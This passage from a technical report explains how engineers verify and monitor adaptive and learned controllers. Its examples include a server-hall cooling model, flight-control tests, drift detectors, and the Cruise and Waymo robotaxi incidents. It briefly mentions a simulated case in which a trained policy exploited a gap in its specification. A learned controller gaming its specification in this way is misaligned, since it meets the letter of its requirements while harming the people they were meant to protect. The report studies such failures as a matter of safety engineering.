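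Suppose the servers run at 10% load for a holiday week, and a cold draught cools the air by 0.05 °C per minute. The estimate θ̂ starts at the correct value of 0.5. The air never falls more than 0.25 °C below the reference model, a gap smaller than the sensor error. But the adaptation law can adjust only θ̂, so it compensates for the draught by lowering θ̂ almost to zero. When the servers return to full load, the air at first warms by 0.45 °C per minute, nearly as fast as it would with the cooling off. It peaks at 26.7 °C before the estimate recovers.

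Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, warns that even a limited disturbance can make a parameter grow without bound, a problem control engineers call parameter drift. A specification that covers only the tracking error would miss the drift until conditions changed.

Drift is most likely when the plant is quiet. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that a controller may find a good action before it has learned the right parameters. The error then disappears, and learning stops. Engineers can add a small test signal to keep the plant moving, which improves learning but makes control less steady. They can also switch learning off when the error is small, so that the controller doesn't learn from noise.

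### Stability margins

A feedback loop becomes unstable if its corrections are too strong or arrive too late. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the corrections can grow before this happens. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle, at the frequency where a signal is the same size after one trip round the loop. The time-delay margin is the extra lag it can tolerate in seconds or minutes. Conventional flight controllers commonly need a gain margin of about 2 and a phase margin of 45°.

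At a constant load, the hall's equations are linear, so engineers can calculate its margins exactly. Strengthening the corrections by any factor would not make the loop unstable, so the limit comes from delay. The table again assumes full load and an initial estimate of 0.3.

| Adaptation gain γ | Largest error, °C | Phase margin | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adaptation) | 1.00 | 90° | 7.9 minutes |
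| 0.01 | 0.74 | 76° | 6.5 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 35° | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 | 0.17 | 11° | 12 seconds |

For γ = 0.1, the critical cycle lasts 18 minutes, so 35° of it is about 1.7 minutes. Faster adaptation makes the system follow the model more closely but tolerate less delay. With γ = 1, a half-minute delay in cooling would make the temperature swings grow. An engineer who tuned γ in a simulator without delays would therefore choose the value in the table that tolerates the least delay.

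In most adaptive controllers, the control law multiplies the parameters by the plant's motion, as in the term kₓx. The action then adapts at a speed proportional to γx², where γ is the adaptation gain, so a movement twice as large makes it adapt four times as fast. A phase margin calculated for a gentle turn therefore does not apply to a sharp one. Stepanyan and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, an adaptive controller keeps at least the gain margin of its reference model. But a stronger response has the same effect as a higher adaptation gain, so this margin cannot be interpreted as it would be for a conventional controller.

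Stepanyan and colleagues proposed metrics that need only the plant's inputs and outputs. Engineers can still measure gain and phase margins if they first freeze the controller's parameters. To find the delay margin, they lengthen the delay in simulation until the response exceeds a threshold, such as twice its size without the delay. The other metrics compare the adaptive controller with the reference model. According to Nguyen's 2018 summary, they cover overshoot, the error that remains after the response settles, and the limits on control action. He also noted that the metrics still needed validation in simulations and flight tests.

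A damaged aircraft may be unable to follow the original reference model, so Stepanyan and colleagues build a new one for each kind of damage. They can do this in a simulator because they know exactly what damage they have introduced. In a real emergency nobody would have that information, and the controller might try to follow a model that the aircraft cannot match.

### The X-15 and the F-15

One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. This system raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then reduced it. It needed a high gain in thin air because the control surfaces had little effect there, and it was supposed to lower the gain in thicker air.

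On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls as pilot Michael Adams climbed. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its flight, at about 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at around 120,000 feet but then began pitching up and down rapidly. The adaptive system kept its gain close to the maximum as the air thickened, and the oscillation grew until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

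The accident board concluded that Adams had lost control because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. The electrical disturbance had added to his workload. The adaptive system's oscillation then prevented a recovery. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, attributes the crash solely to adaptive control, which leaves out how the spin began. The crash still shows that a rule for adjusting one gain can fail when the aircraft leaves the conditions its designers expected.

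NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller used a model of the undamaged aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. The network trained during flight to correct the difference between the desired and the actual motion. Researchers could imitate damage using the aircraft's canards, which are small movable surfaces ahead of the wings.

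Gupta and colleagues built a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the network's output. In a simulated canard failure, the interval widened, then narrowed as the pilot's commands gave the network data to learn from. A narrow interval suggests that the network has settled, but not that the aircraft is safe. In the same simulator, the network greatly reduced the sudden pitching after one type of canard fault but hardly affected it after the opposite type.

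In flight tests reported by John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes in 2007, adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response when one tail surface was artificially locked. It also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections enlarge the aircraft's motion. A comparison with a reference model that leaves out the pilot can miss this problem, because pilots adapt too.

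### Reinforcement learning on a Citation II

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe a controller that starts with no model of the aircraft. Researchers from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center flew it on a Cessna Citation II business jet. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, software moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and fits a simple linear model to the aircraft's response. The controller then estimates a combined total of the future tracking errors and control effort under its policy, and improves the policy to reduce that total.

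In early trials, the controller learned in stages and then fixed its parameters. Later it went on learning throughout the flight test. It controlled only pitch or roll in each trial and followed automatic commands, with no pilot in the loop. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023:

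| Trials | Number | Missed the specification |
|---|---|---|
| First ten, learning in stages | 10 | 5 |
| Later trials with flaps and landing gear fixed | 20 | 0 |
| Landing gear, or flaps up to 15°, moved during the trial | 4 | 0 |
| Flaps moved to 40° and back during the trial | 2 | 2 |

In two of the early failures, the learned parameters were inverted, and in one of these the controller's commands were inverted too. The researchers changed the learning procedure between trials, so the later improvement is encouraging but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Some trials with an oscillating response were also counted as successes, which suggests that the specification left room for judgement.

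The two failures with moving flaps matter most for the intended use, because damage in service would also come without warning. The controller coped when the flaps were already at 40° before it began learning, although its response oscillated slightly. It failed when they moved to 40° and back during flight. The researchers had not yet tested turbulence, engine failure or handling by pilots. They also reset the parameters after every trial, so they could not observe drift over weeks.

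### Limiting how the parameters change

The simplest protection is a permitted range for each parameter, which engineers enforce with a method called projection. If a law would push a parameter past its limit, the software holds it at the limit. Suppose the hall's engineers restrict θ̂ to between 0.25 and 0.5. After the holiday week, the air would then warm by at most 0.2 °C per minute and peak at about 25.7 °C instead of 26.7 °C. But if the owner installed servers that raised θ to 0.8, the estimate would stop at 0.5 and the air would settle 1.5 °C above the target. Nguyen warns that even with limits, an aircraft can become unstable if its behaviour changes substantially.

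Engineers can also limit the speed of adaptation. A cap on how much θ̂ may change per hour gives operators time to notice a problem, though small steps in the wrong direction still add up. Another option is to pull the parameters back towards their design values. Nguyen, in *Verifiable Adaptive Control with Analytical Stability Margins by Optimal Control Modification*, adds a term of this kind for linear plants with unknown coefficients. A simplified version for the hall at full load is

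dθ̂/dt = γ[e − 5(θ̂ − 0.3)].

As γ grows, the tolerable delay now approaches 3.9 minutes instead of zero. In exchange, the controller leaves a permanent error of 0.5 °C, half the error without adaptation. Nguyen's method similarly gives up perfect tracking for a delay margin that engineers can calculate in advance.

Rushby prefers to put the adaptive controller inside a Simplex architecture, with a conventional certified controller as the backup. He points out that a conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of control settings for different speeds and weights, each certified separately. A backup that only had to keep the aircraft safe, not fly it well, might need far fewer.

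This arrangement suits efficiency improvements better than emergencies. A damaged aircraft may need to leave the envelope calculated for an undamaged one, so a pilot or an automatic switch must remove the protection when that happens. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would use a manual one. He also thinks it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage in advance, since part of any surface might break off cleanly or stay attached and flap.

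### Releasing a new policy only after a test

If the plant changes slowly, the controller doesn't have to learn while it runs the plant. Operators can keep the current policy fixed, train a copy on recorded data and install the copy only after it passes a test. The controller can then no longer adapt within seconds, but engineers can examine each version before it controls anything.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a permitted error probability δ. For any data D, the algorithm a must satisfy

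Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical version works in three steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a promising policy that it expects to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in place.

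Suppose the hall's new policy may have bad days at most 5% of the time, with δ = 0.05. If it has one bad day in 100 independent test days, the upper bound is 4.7% and the algorithm releases the policy. With two bad days the bound is 6.2%, so the algorithm returns nothing, even though the observed rate is 2%.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on insulin dosing in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A person injecting insulin before a meal can calculate the dose as

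carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF,

where CR and CF describe how that person responds to insulin. With 60 g of carbohydrate, a CR of 10, glucose 60 mg/dL above target and a CF of 30, the dose is 8 units. The algorithm looked for better values of CR and CF for a simulated patient, provided that low glucose did not become more common. To judge new values from old records, it gave more weight to days on which the old policy had happened to choose similar ones.

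A conventional learning algorithm often proposed values that made low glucose more common. The Seldonian algorithm kept such mistakes within the permitted rate, but needed more data before proposing a change. Some versions of the method use a bound that is only approximately valid for small samples, so their guarantee is also approximate.

The guarantee covers one run of the algorithm. If an operator ran it every week with δ = 0.05, and each run independently had the full 5% chance of releasing a bad policy, the chance of releasing at least one bad policy in a year would be 93%. Setting δ = 0.001 would lower that to about 5%, but each test would need more data. Like other statistical tests, the method assumes that future days resemble the recorded ones.

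### Rules on changes after approval

US law has allowed medical device makers to get some changes approved in advance since December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the document that describes them a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
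- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain it every quarter and release the new version only if time below 70 mg/dL does not increase in a specified test. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can install updates that follow it without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. FDA guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals or patients, but the maker has to describe these in advance too. A plan therefore suits foreseeable improvements more than open-ended learning.

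The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) limits what a machine may learn to do. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must also enable software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

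The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine's learning nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. An independent body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot before it hits someone. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may disagree about whether the term covers a network that stopped learning before sale.

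Civil aviation has no comparable procedure for controllers that learn in flight. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, recommends starting with a safety case and deriving requirements for the whole system from it. The requirements should state when adaptation may begin, give each learned parameter a known and verifiable range, and specify how the system detects a violation and what it falls back on. The study also recommends monitoring stability during flight and moving gradually between conventional and adaptive control to avoid jolting the aircraft.

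Wilkinson and colleagues wanted regulators to rely more on mathematical analysis than on testing, because a controller could learn far too many combinations of parameters to test. They believed that existing rules could accommodate this without major change, but that engineers still lacked ways to group the possible parameter values into a manageable number of classes and to measure how much of that range their checks had covered. In 2024, Konatala and colleagues reported that the FAA had still not certified any adaptive flight controller for use in US civil airspace.

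## Detecting after deployment that the evidence no longer applies

The safety evidence for a controller with fixed parameters can also stop applying, because the plant and its surroundings change. Every proof, envelope and test depends on assumptions about them, and engineers can keep checking many of these assumptions while the controller runs.

### Turning assumptions into measurements

Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down the conditions under which each learned component should work, such as sensor quality, maximum delay and operating domain. When a condition fails, the component should report its status as unknown or degraded instead of passing on a result that looks normal. For the server hall, the list might be:

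| Assumption | Evidence that depends on it | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The air warms by at most 0.5 °C per minute | Safety envelope | Server power |
| The backup stops the rise within 4 minutes | Safety envelope | Time taken in monthly test starts |
| The sensor is accurate to 0.5 °C | Safety envelope | Difference from a second sensor |
| The learned controller needs the backup once in two years | Overall failure rate | Number of backup starts |
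| Outdoor temperature and server load stay within the tested range | All tests | Both quantities |
| Days in service resemble the test days | Statistical tests | How often each kind of day occurs |

Two sensors each accurate to within 0.5 °C can differ by at most 1 °C. A larger difference proves that at least one is faulty but doesn't show which, and if both drift together, their readings will still agree.

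The last two assumptions are easy to confuse. Suppose the hall was tested at outdoor temperatures up to 38 °C, in a year with ten days above 35 °C. A later year with forty such days could stay within the operating domain but still be a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in testing and in service. If the controller fails only on those hot days, its failure rate would be four times the measured one.

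### New racks in the server hall

Suppose the owner installs denser racks, and the air now warms by 0.9 °C per minute with the cooling off. The monitor still starts the backup at a reading of 29 °C.

| Worst case, °C | Old racks | New racks |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature when the reading is just under 29 °C | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Rise before the next check | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rise while the backup takes effect | 2.0 | 3.6 |
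| Hottest air | 32.0 | 34.0 |

As long as the main cooling can handle the extra heat, the air stays at its usual temperature, every formula holds with its usual margin, and no temperature check fails. The danger appears only when that cooling stops. In the earlier example, the controller keeps the air at 25 °C under full load, and a nine-minute interruption used to warm it to 29.5 °C. Now the same interruption could warm it to about 33 °C, even though the backup starts. With full load on one day in 10 and such an interruption on one day in 50, this would happen on about one day in 500, compared with the owner's target of once in 100 years.

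A power meter can reveal the problem much earlier, because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the hall drew 500 kW when engineers measured it warming at 0.5 °C per minute, it would warm at about 0.9 °C per minute when drawing 900 kW. The meter shows this increase only once the new servers are busy, so the owner should also have to report new equipment before switching it on.

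Engineers can confirm how fast the hall warms by briefly stopping the cooling while the hall is cool. Each temperature reading may be wrong by 0.5 °C, so the measured rise may be wrong by 1 °C. To tell a rate of 0.5 °C per minute from one of 0.9 °C per minute with certainty, they would need to leave the cooling off for just over five minutes.

Repeating the original calculation with the new rate gives a switching point of 32 − 3.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 27 °C. But the learned controller normally keeps the air between 25 and 27 °C, depending on the load, so the backup would keep starting in ordinary operation. The calculation is also valid only if the backup can remove the extra heat; otherwise, no switching point is low enough.

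### Control charts and novelty detectors

To look for changes that no single meter shows, engineers can compare recent data with data from the period when they gathered the evidence. They have to choose the quantity carefully, because the controller corrects for many changes and so keeps some measurements steady. If a filter clogs, for example, the fans run faster and the air temperature stays the same, but cooling takes more energy, so energy use is a better quantity to compare. Software can forecast each day's cooling energy from the server load and the weather, and engineers can track the forecast error.

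A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm when a measurement strays too far from its usual value. The simplest kind looks at one day at a time and might set the limit at three standard deviations above the mean. A cumulative sum chart adds up small excesses. Each day it adds the error, measured in standard deviations, and subtracts 0.5. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm at 4.77. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average times to an alarm are:

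| Change in the forecast error | Single-day limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 days | 740 days |
| Up by 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| Up by 3 standard deviations | 2 days | 2.5 days |

The cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes much sooner than the single-day limit does, but it detects large changes slightly later. A false alarm every 740 days may be acceptable in one hall, but a company with 100 halls would get about one a week.

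A novelty detector measures how far each input lies from the training inputs. It can detect unfamiliar combinations, such as full load on a freezing night, even if each condition appeared separately in training. But unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, and the detector can miss dangers that don't make the inputs unusual. For example, if the controller receives only the temperature and the load as a percentage, the new racks produce no unusual inputs.

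### Betting that something has changed

A control chart with a fixed limit will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Conformal test martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

Each day, the software computes p, the share of all forecast errors so far, including today's, that are at least as large as today's. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from rounding. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that p will be small. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p each day. This bet is fair if nothing has changed, because the average multiplier is then 1. If the errors grow and p is 0.1 every day, the money grows by 40% a day and passes 100 on the fourteenth day.

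The alarm goes off when the bettor's money reaches 100 units. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the chance were higher, a bettor who started with 1 unit and stopped at 100 would expect to finish with more than 1 unit, which is impossible in a fair game. More generally, if nothing has changed, an alarm set at c units has at most a 1/c chance of ever going off.

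Prinster and colleagues compared this test with one that checks directly whether a neural network's predictions fall outside their stated ranges too often. They changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes in three datasets and counted the observations before an alarm. They also ran a version of each test that, like a control chart, limits only the average frequency of false alarms.

| Data | Betting, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Checking ranges, same limit | Betting, one false alarm per 20,000 observations | Checking ranges, same limit |
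|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

None of these datasets comes from a controller, but such differences in detection delay would matter for one. Suppose the hall supplied one observation a day and underwent a change as dangerous as the new racks but harder to detect. If dangerous interruptions occurred on one day in 500 on average, the chance of at least one before the alarm would be about 21% with a delay of 116 days and 66% with a delay of 537 days.

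More frequent readings wouldn't necessarily help. Like conformal prediction, the test requires exchangeability, but temperatures in a hall are more alike a minute apart than hours apart. A test on raw minute-by-minute temperatures could therefore raise a false alarm on any hot afternoon. Seasons cause the same problem in daily data, but more slowly.

Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, can adjust to mild changes in the inputs by giving more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. A second betting test uses only the inputs. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the adjustment to work. If only the main test does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as it would with the new racks. In an experiment with a harmless shift in the medical data, the ordinary betting test raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not.

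Betting tests can also become slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) studies a version that compares new data with a fixed reference set. The bets are slightly unfavourable to allow for the set's limited size, so the bettor loses money while nothing changes and has to win it back later. In one simulation, the median detection delay was 24 observations when the change was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

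Liu and colleagues instead divide the starting money among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each holds its share until then, so some bettors still have their full stake when the change comes. They tested this on a stream of 8,000 clean photographs followed by ones corrupted by, for example, blur or noise. With a 5% false-alarm limit and 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. They also prove that any detector with this kind of limit must slow down to some extent. Their test tracks a single score, in this case an image classifier's uncertainty, and cannot detect a change that doesn't affect that score.

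### Forecasting a violation

Predictive monitoring forecasts the rest of the run to give warning before a violation. It calculates the robustness margin of the forecast and subtracts an allowance, based on conformal prediction, for forecasting errors.

In the earlier conformal prediction example, the 95% allowance for the hall's daily peak was 1.2 °C, based on 99 past days. If today's forecast peak is 30 °C, the forecast margin of "always (T ≤ 32)" is 2 °C, and subtracting the allowance leaves a guaranteed margin of 0.8 °C. If the forecast peak were 31 °C, the guaranteed margin would be −0.2 °C and the monitor would raise an alarm, although the day might still be safe.

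This guarantee requires the days in service to resemble the 99 past days. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend it to shifts of a limited size. One measure of size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Engineers set an upper bound ε on this distance. For a permitted error rate δ and n past runs, the monitor then uses the forecasting error in position

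(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

With ε = 0.03, the hall's monitor uses the 98th error instead of the 95th. If the 98th is 1.9 °C, the guaranteed margin for a forecast peak of 30 °C falls from 0.8 to 0.1 °C. With ε = 0.05, the monitor would need a 100th error, but there are only 99, so it can't guarantee any margin. This happens whenever ε is at least δ.

The researchers illustrated the method with the height of a simulated F-16, allowing a 20% error rate. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration runs and 3.5 feet to the test runs, and set ε to 0.142. When they applied the method directly to the margin of the whole formula, only the adjusted version reached the intended 80% success rate.

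Choosing the bound ε is the hard part. For a simulated robot arm, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues took 800 runs under each set of conditions and estimated the distance between the two distributions of forecasting errors. An operator can do this only after collecting runs in service. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extend the method to drone swarms in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), and acknowledge that the bound is often unknown beforehand. In practice, engineers then choose it as a safety allowance. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues learn STL formulas from data without having to choose a bound. They use a small set of runs from service to estimate how much more or less common each kind of run has become, and weight the past results accordingly, so their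 guarantee depends on that estimate.

A correct bound can still allow rare disasters. The new racks change the air temperature only when the cooling stops. If that happens on one day in 50, the distance between old and new days is at most 0.02, and a monitor designed for ε = 0.02 keeps its 95% guarantee. But the guarantee allows the forecast to be wrong on 5% of days, which could include every day when the air exceeds 32 °C.

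### Monitoring through a camera

A thermometer directly measures the quantity in the hall's formulas, but a vehicle's monitor may have to estimate distances from images, and those estimates can be wrong. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate robustness margins from images. They used conformal prediction to calculate a lower bound for each margin, and the monitor certifies a moment as safe if the bound is positive. Engineers can combine the basic rules into new formulas without retraining the network.

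The researchers tested the monitor on 567 driving scenes from Waymo, each 8.8 seconds long. The images were small bird's-eye views drawn from recorded data, which are easier to interpret than photographs from a moving car. One version of the guarantee gives a 90% chance that the bounds are valid at a randomly chosen moment, and a stricter version gives the same chance that they are valid throughout a scene. Each rule below covers the previous 0.4 seconds.

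| Rule | Moments when it was true | Certified, random moment | Certified, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough clearance in front | 100% | 96.9% | 64.1% |
| One of three safety-critical rules | 62% | 32.6% | 4.3% |
| All three safety-critical rules | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

With the stricter guarantee, the monitor certified so few moments under the safety-critical rules that a car relying on it would have to hand over to its backup almost constantly. With the weaker guarantee, it wrongly certified 31.9% of the moments when cars broke one of these rules. This is compatible with the 90% guarantee because cars broke that rule in only 4% of all moments.

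Kapoor and colleagues' monitor compares camera images with reference images. In a simulated navigation task, a threshold chosen to miss fewer events raised the share of goal arrivals detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. With recordings of a real robot, the monitor identified the correct order of the task's phases in four of five episodes and failed where different phases looked alike.

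Camera monitors also depend on images in service resembling those used for calibration. A dirty lens could cause errors in both the controller and the monitor at once, so a separate sensor such as radar would give better protection.

### Changes that cause no alarm

Monitoring covers only what engineers measure. If nobody records the noise outside the server hall, the fans could keep the neighbours awake for years without triggering an alarm.

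Rare failures are as hard to count in service as they are in tests, so engineers have to monitor whether the assumptions behind the evidence still hold, and track early warning signs that occur more often, such as a backup system starting.

The controller can also change the data that the monitor relies on. The steadier it keeps the air, the less its records show about how the hall behaves without cooling. Replacing the old thermostat changes the usual temperatures, so a detector that uses the thermostat's records as its reference may raise an alarm on the first day. Switching the reference to records made under the new controller stops the alarm but doesn't show that the new temperatures are safe. Updating the reference every month can hide a slow deterioration, because each month may look much like the one before.

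### Deciding beforehand what an alarm will trigger

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. It attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in that argument. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing the threshold suggests that a claim is false, even if nobody has been harmed. The hall's indicators might be:

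| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 500 kW | Limit the load until engineers recalculate the envelope |
| Difference between two temperature sensors | 1 °C | Use the higher reading and find the faulty sensor |
| Time the backup takes to stop the rise | 3.5 minutes | Repair the backup and keep the hall cooler meanwhile |
| Backup starts | A second start within six months | Return to the old thermostat until engineers find the cause |
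| Betting test on cooling energy | 100 | Investigate and repeat the affected tests |

The power and sensor thresholds follow from the assumptions. The limit of 3.5 minutes leaves time for a repair before the backup exceeds the 4 minutes in the envelope calculation. Setting the threshold for backup starts requires a judgement about false alarms. If the controller needs the backup once in two years, and the starts are independent, two starts will fall within six months of each other by chance about once in nine years. If it needs the backup every month, the second start will come after about two months on average.

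Engineers should set these thresholds before deployment, because once the controller is saving money, its owner has a reason to dismiss alarms as false and raise the thresholds.

For the new racks, the quickest response is to narrow the operating domain. Holding the servers to 55% of their new maximum power keeps the warming rate just below 0.5 °C per minute, so the original switching point remains valid. A backup that takes effect in 1 minute 45 seconds would also let the monitor keep switching at 29 °C under full load. Otherwise, the owner could withdraw the learned controller, lower the switching point to 27 °C and return to the old thermostat, which kept the air at 23 °C. That would use more energy. Engineers would also first have to check that the thermostat and the backup can handle the extra heat, because a change in the plant that triggers an alarm can undermine the evidence for the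 fallback as well as for the learned controller.

Withdrawing a learned controller is harder when the process it controls can't stop. An aircraft in flight needs a controller that can at least bring it to a runway, and a patient still needs insulin after the automated pump switches off. Developers therefore have to test the transfer of control as well as the fallback.

An alarm may also lead to retraining. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, for credit-risk predictions, intervening only after detecting drift reduced the total cost of interventions from 45 to 12 units over nine years. Avoiding unnecessary retraining could save even more for a physical controller, because each new version needs new tests.

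The list of assumptions shows which evidence engineers have to replace. With the new racks, a proof that the network runs the fans at 45% or more between 27 and 31 °C still holds, because the network hasn't changed. But the engineers have to redo the envelope calculation with the new warming rate, repeat the trials that included cooling interruptions, and check whether 45% is still enough.

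## Harm caused by controllers that meet their specification

A monitor can only check requirements that someone has written down, so a controller can satisfy all of them and still hurt people. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call a difference between intended and specified behaviour a "semantic gap". They trace such gaps to unpredictable surroundings, system complexity, and decisions that once relied on human intuition or ethical judgement. Unlike the formula-writing errors described earlier, a semantic gap can remain even when the formula expresses exactly what its author meant.

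In most of the cases below, engineers wrote the harmful rule by hand. The simulated case is the only one in which a trained policy exploited a gap in the specification.

### A "safe state" that was unsafe

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

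Cruise's software chose its response to a collision by estimating what the car had hit and on which side. The car was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, and to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact. Engineers call the goal of these manoeuvres a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

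Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of that lane. Exponent, a consulting firm whose analysis Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed.

The car therefore followed the rule for the collision it had recorded, which was not the one that had happened. This was partly a perception error. But the rule also allowed the car to move when its software had only a poor estimate of where an injured person was. Koopman argues that the position of everyone nearby, including anyone under the car, should be unambiguous before it moves. The missing clause might be:

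always (stopped after contact implies (speed = 0 until a person has checked))

Applying this clause does not require knowing the side of the impact or using the map. The software had correctly detected a collision, and it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, or about three seconds after the car first stopped, but by then it was moving again.

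Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company said that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), an investigation summary by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

Before the collision, a deep-learning model predicted that the pedestrian would clear the car's lane in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing it. The pull-over seems to have come from a written protocol, although Cruise redacted much of the analysis. Cruise also paid for the analysis, and Koopman advises readers to assume it shows the company in the best possible light.

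### Many copies acting at once

Koopman suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have led Cruise to let its cars move without waiting for remote help. Two years later, cars from its competitor Waymo caused harm by waiting.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for it before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

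On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but from about 5 pm they sent far more requests than usual and the answers came late. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

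*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those two and a half hours on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but concedes it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

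A rule that works for a few cars can fail when many cars follow it. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. During a power cut, each moving car asks for confirmation every ten minutes. If there are more than 400 cars, requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them, and the queue grows until only 400 cars are still moving.

| Cars in the area | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
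|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | About 10 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 1,600 | 160 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

In each row of these made-up numbers, every car obeys the same rule. The specification lacks a clause that limits the whole fleet, such as "always (cars waiting in traffic ≤ 20)". No single car can check that clause, and a test of one car at one dark signal would also miss the problem.

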